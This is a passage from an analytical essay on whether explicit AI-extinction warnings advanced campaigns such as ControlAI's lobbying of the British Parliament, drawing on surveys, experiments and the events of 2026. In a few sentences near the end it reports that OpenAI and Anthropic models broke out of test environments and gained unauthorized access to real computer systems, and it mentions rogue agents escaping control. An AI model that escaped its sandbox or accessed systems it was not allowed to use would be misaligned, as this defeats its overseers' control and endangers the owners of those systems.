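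Explicit warnings have not yet caused any of these harms. Governments didn't impose a pause, and alignment researchers have gone on testing their ideas on much stronger models. Belrose's assumption that AI would improve gradually if left alone looks weaker now that METR has estimated that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, though a doubling is still far from the sudden jump she feared. As for the culture war, PauseAI's leaders saw political parties starting to take opposing positions on AI in 2026, even though no pause was in place.

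### Ethics researchers and alignment researchers

Colbourn hoped to work with researchers who study present harms, such as biased software, surveillance and fake news, because they too wanted limits on data and computing power. But many of them resented the extinction warnings. In 2023, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reported that many AI researchers and ethicists Nature had spoken to were frustrated by the doomsday talk. It gave two reasons. Describing AI as all-powerful encourages countries to race for it, which helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. It also lets a small group of similar executives and technologists dominate the debate.

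The first reason is similar to Campos's fear that talk of the danger would draw governments into the race. Both sides had this kind of worry about explicit warnings, but they disagreed about whether the danger was real.

Even asking about extinction caused resentment. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that people were using vague, hyped-up notions as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it was worth knowing whether most researchers thought extinction was a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

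In 2026, O'Donovan and colleagues repeated the complaint, accusing AI safety of putting speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate ones that affect some people more than others. They had surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named bias (4.5%) or hype (5.1%). Another 4% named alignment and control, which many people would count as part of the same worry.

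A researcher could think that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still name "misinformation" as her main worry, because she is sure of it and sees it every day. The two camps look less separate when experts can pick several risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by just 26.8% of the experts, while 22.1% chose disinformation and 21.6% chose dangerous AI capabilities. Random choices would have given each area 12.5%.

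### Did researchers become more or less worried?

If the explicit warnings had cost the campaigners many researchers' trust, surveys might show concern falling after 2023. The AI Impacts surveys are the best place to check because they have used almost identical questions for years. AI Impacts reports that researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar has been at least 5% in every survey. Researchers gave similar answers about this risk in 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came between the two surveys. Over the same period, they brought their forecast for high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years.

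AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the extinction question and still compares them with researchers' answers from 2023.

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey can't fill the gap, because they asked a different question and asked it only once. They also thought the AI Impacts question was badly framed, since it treated researchers as if they could predict the future. AI Impacts criticized their survey in turn for a response rate of 4%, against its own 15%. (O'Donovan and colleagues reported 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The answers they analyzed came from 4.3% of the people they invited.)

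More recent signs, including support for a slowdown in the survey that Sandle reported, suggest greater concern. In September 2026, several people at leading companies also spoke with a bluntness previously associated with MIRI. Jacob Coxon, who had trained new models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

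Some of this may be older fear that people are now more willing to express. Coxon wrote, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers softened their words for the press but sounded afraid when he talked to them. Duleba had complained of the same habit in 2024 and asked people who had kept quiet to speak up. Hubinger and Nanda also work on safety, so their views are weak evidence of what the typical author of a machine learning paper thinks.

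Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that same week, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). He feared that AI would start improving itself rapidly. Advances in AI models could explain his new concern even if campaigners had no influence on him.

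These surveys and statements can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of better AI, because the warnings and AI's capabilities have grown together since the end of 2022. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) has the same problem. Before the event began, an audience at Harvard gave an average extinction risk of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. Possible explanations included who chose to attend, a change in the question's wording, and more than two years of progress in AI. A campaign may have lost some researchers' trust while new models frightened others, leaving no visible change overall.

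## Did explicit warnings bring results quickly enough to matter?

Campaigners who were willing to annoy some researchers expected to get government action before AGI arrived, which they considered more important. Their warnings therefore had to work faster than gradual outreach, which by the rough estimate above takes two to twelve years to go from a first conversation to a safer system. ControlAI's campaign in Britain is the best documented attempt, because its staff talked to politicians about extinction from the first meeting and kept count of the results.

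### Cold emails to Parliament

ControlAI began writing to British lawmakers in December 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. Its staff email a politician to ask for a meeting. There, an adviser explains what superintelligence is, why prominent scientists think it could cause human extinction, and what laws might prevent it, then asks the politician to sign a public statement. Later, ControlAI asks supportive politicians for something harder, such as a speech, an amendment or a bill.

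The statement is milder than the briefing. It notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It also says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and it asks the government to keep a promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign's home page, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, but a politician could sign the statement without supporting a ban.

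By February 2026, a little over a year after the first emails, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, gained 112 supporters, and started work in other countries. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, counted 279 lawmakers briefed by March, plus more than 90 US congressional offices. In Canada, where ControlAI had one employee, its work led to parliamentary hearings at which Connor Leahy and MIRI's Malo Bourgon testified.

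About half of the British lawmakers who had a briefing then supported the campaign, close to the 41% of Arkose's professionals who said a call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Both figures measure what people agreed to soon after a conversation, although a politician's signature is public and so is a slightly bigger commitment than an answer on a feedback form.

### Is persuasion the easy part?

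Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan, concluded that ignorance had been the main obstacle. He divided the work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. He argued that persuasion was the easiest part because lawmakers already care about staying alive. Most of those he had in mind had never heard of superintelligence. Policy experts had warned ControlAI that politicians couldn't listen to talk of extinction and had recommended focusing on current issues instead. Alfour thought the 112 supporters proved them wrong.

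The British public hadn't given much thought to the danger of extinction from AI. In October 2024, Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without suggesting any. An estimated 9% of British adults named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons.

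Alfour then accused the AI safety community of avoiding the subject for a decade. In his view, people kept finding respectable alternatives to telling the public, such as interpretability, testing models or writing policy papers that barely mentioned extinction. As a result, he thought, politicians were hearing about the danger only after the race to superintelligence had begun.

One critic was unimpressed by the total of 112 supporters. By the critic's count, only 35 of them sat in the 650-member House of Commons, and the rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the 35 at random and found that one had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing about AI or remarks about deepfakes, sexualized images and data centers. That same month, 33 members had signed another motion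 about AI. The critic also doubted that two debates in the Lords meant much, since the chamber discusses several subjects every working day.

Alfour replied that he had set out to show that the experts were wrong about what politicians would listen to. The signatures are good evidence for that narrow claim, but much weaker evidence for his other suggestion, that briefing lawmakers does more good than testing models. The two activities also depend on each other, since the one speech the critic found relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior.

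Another commenter said that information may be enough to get someone to sign a vague statement, but that lawmakers would have to accept a whole view of the danger before passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. Alfour answered that he wanted a series of public actions, each harder than the last.

ControlAI's supporters did try to change the law. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the Commons, and about ten colleagues proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI had helped draft the amendment. On September 8 Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 members of the two houses, including 15 former ministers, then signed a letter asking Prime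 Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and pursue an international agreement.

In May, 93 members of the two houses supported ControlAI's call for regulation. If most of the September signatories came from that group, more than a third of those supporters were willing to go further within four months, which would support Alfour's idea of increasing difficulty. But the government said the bill was not the right approach, and backbenchers can seldom pass a bill without the government's help. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

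### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

In 2026 two writers, one of them posting as lgonza, compared ControlAI's parliamentary work with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest they had found. Their assessment was not fully independent, because both belonged to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. They also invited ControlAI to comment on their draft.

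By May 5, 2026, they had counted 125 supporters after sixteen months of work by about three advisers. The last column of the table shows each campaign's supporters per year of staff time spent on lawmakers.

| Campaign | Aim | Supporters | Time | Staff working on lawmakers | Supporters per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding AI regulation | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
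| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 246 | 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 3 to 5 | 17 to 29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 | 6 to 12 |

ControlAI did well by this measure, though Zero Hour may have done better. Zero Hour, however, had some 75,000 registered supporters, while ControlAI had to explain a danger that few lawmakers knew about. But People's Pledge recruited 87 members of the Commons, the chamber that matters most for passing laws, in a single year. Only about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters in the two houses sat there.

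The Big Ask is the most useful comparison on speed because it ended in a law. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005, the government announced a climate bill eighteen months later, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. On the same schedule, ControlAI would have had a government bill by June 2026 and would have a law by June 2028. It had only an amendment by June 2026. Lgonza and the co-author chose well-known and relatively successful campaigns, so a typical campaign probably takes longer.

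June 2028 would be too late if AI outperforms the best human researchers in 2027, as Kokotajlo's group thinks it probably will, and human decisions stop mattering then. It would be early enough if Ord's forecast is right. In the earlier model, a campaign that takes three and a half years breaks even if it does about as much good as successful outreach when the median wait for AGI is nine years (W = 1.01), or about three-quarters as much when the median is four (W = 0.75). A British law would also not cover most of the leading companies, which develop AI largely in the United States and China, so ControlAI would still need the international agreement.

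ControlAI also had little access to ministers, who could have sped things up. lgonza and the co-author found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They noted that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. But if the companies used those meetings to argue against binding rules, ministers heard that argument far more often than ControlAI's.

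### What makes the public act?

PauseAI's leaders thought politicians would act only if voters pushed them. Experiments suggest that extinction is a poor way to get voters to push.

In March 2026 the research organization Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers scored each harm on an index of people's willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100, lost jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores are relative, so they don't show what share of participants were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so some of the willingness was genuine.

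The index doesn't show how much the groups differed in actual behavior. In an earlier funding proposal for such experiments, Social Change Lab planned to divide people into eight groups. If the trial did the same, each group had about 430 people. The margin of error for the difference in petition-signing rates between two groups would then be about six percentage points, so the trial could have detected a large effect on signing but might have missed a small one.

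In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues got a similar ranking by another method. They wrote 18 messages, three each about children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each round. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last. Trippenbach and colleagues called extinction the weakest theme in every demographic group, although it came fourth out of six among 18-to-24-year-olds.

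This method forces people to choose between messages, so a message can come last and still move some of them. Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a subject, and one odd message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that the response to extinction was weak because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. They thought the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might catch people's attention and then make them dismiss the message. Their experiment didn't test any of these explanations. They did credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, but said its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second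 World War. If that is right, warnings about AI might work better once people have seen an AI system do something frightening. Both experiments took place before the summer of 2026, when two companies reported that their models had broken out of test environments.

Extinction messages do better when researchers measure concern. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. This is evidence against the claim that talk of doomsday distracts the public from present problems. But a person can worry about extinction, or support a law to prevent it, without doing anything. In October 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Campaigners already had public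 support for such rules but lacked people who would write letters or change their vote.

The difference also appeared outside the experiments. In February 2026, about 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest so far, in London. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people in a small Pennsylvania town signed a petition against a data center, and the project was dropped. The comparison is uneven, because a town has the power to reject a data center but not to ban superintelligence. Still, residents had a specific proposal to oppose and someone nearby who could stop it, and a campaign about extinction can seldom offer people either.

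### A book, a statement and YouTube

Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a New York Times bestseller in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute's call that year for a prohibition on superintelligence gathered more than 100,000 signatures, from people as different as Geoffrey Hinton and the Republican strategist Steve Bannon. Both reached large audiences within weeks. The signatures don't show how many people changed their minds, because anyone who already feared superintelligence could sign.

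ControlAI used advertisements and online video to reach the public. By January 2026 it had worked on 14 videos with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers between them, though subscribers don't watch every video. More than 30,000 people had used its website to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. Extinction warnings can evidently get some people to act, even if those people are a small and unusual part of the audience.

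The messages seem to have had little effect on their own. Lgonza and the co-author estimated that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers brought in five to ten of the 125 supporters, or at best about one for every thousand emails. Face-to-face briefings brought in about one supporter for every two politicians briefed. That is partly because politicians who agree to a meeting are already more open, but the gap is so large that ControlAI's success is probably better evidence for personal lobbying than for public warnings.

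### Where did the political action of September 2026 come from?

Within three weeks in September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence, three senators backed a bill on safety testing, and the White House reached an agreement with six companies. Campaigners had asked for action for years, and the order of events supports giving them credit for some of these steps more than for others.

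Sobel's bill has the clearest connection to a campaign. He was a ControlAI supporter and had worked with the group on the March amendment. He introduced the bill the same day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, so he must have planned it before Coxon's warning spread.

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with similar resignation posts by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024 (6.1 million views) and Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026 (about a million). Coxon's argument wasn't obviously better than theirs, but Evan Hubinger and other safety researchers at Anthropic publicly backed him, and people had meanwhile turned against data centers. In one survey, 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Lichtenberg also described how a belief can spread because people keep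 hearing it, whether or not it is true.

Explicit warnings had been public for years before one spread this widely, and a dispute over electricity bills helped it spread. It also relied on safety researchers inside the companies, such as Hubinger, and earlier field-building had helped create their profession.

Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), he joined Amy Klobuchar and John Thune in backing a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create catastrophic risks, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. The article credited the post with bringing the three together. The timing is consistent with that, but they could hardly have drafted a bill from nothing in four days, and politicians worried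 about the dangers it names long before AI.

Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill on September 23. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that it would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system able to plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The explicit warnings use the same language, and several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill in similar terms. But the headline of Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) connected the bill with AI agents that had already escaped control, rather than with a forecast.

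Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence had little chance in a Republican Congress. It also showed how hard it is to turn a warning into a legal definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they wanted to ban.

The campaigners had the least influence on the White House accord of September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presented it as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company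 boards, and leaves the companies to police themselves. It contains no halt or ban. President Trump, who obtained the accord from the companies, had resisted calls for more government oversight.

Earlier warnings that AI could escape human control may have made officials more likely to see the break-outs as a sign of worse to come than as ordinary security failures. The pending bills may also have made voluntary rules more attractive to the companies. Both effects are plausible, but no official involved has confirmed either, and the break-outs alone would explain an agreement this mild.

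### From activity to safer behavior

A campaign can report activity long before it makes anyone safer, so the table separates what campaigners did from the support they won, the laws that followed, and any change in how companies develop AI. It also includes the break-outs and one piece of safety research for comparison.

| Effort | Activity | Stated support | Law | Changed developer behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
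| Extinction statement, May 2023 | News coverage around the world | Heads of three leading AI companies | None | None: the signatories' companies kept building more powerful systems |
| ControlAI in Britain, from December 2024 | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 | 125 lawmakers for regulation; later, more than 70 for a ban | An amendment and a bill, but no government backing for the bill | None known |
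| ControlAI in Canada and the US | About 100 Canadian lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices | Hearings in Canada | None | None known |
| Book and superintelligence statement, 2025 | A bestseller and wide publicity | More than 100,000 signatures | None | None known |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | More than 100 million views | Safety researchers at Anthropic; Senator Cruz | A possible influence on the Senate testing bill | None known |
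| Break-outs, summer 2026 | No campaign | More than 1,100 AI company employees asked for tools to pace development | A voluntary accord | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests and added monitoring |
| Training on human judgments, from 2017 | Published research | Not needed | None | Standard in OpenAI's commercial language models from 2022 |

The explicit warnings won stated support quickly, often within months. ControlAI went from its first emails to a bill proposing a ban in 21 months, but the government opposed the bill. In about the same time, two years at the fastest, a skilled engineer could begin safety work and see a company use the result to change an AI system.

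Companies have also shown that they can agree with a warning and carry on. Basu reported that Anthropic told investors in a leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The same document set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.
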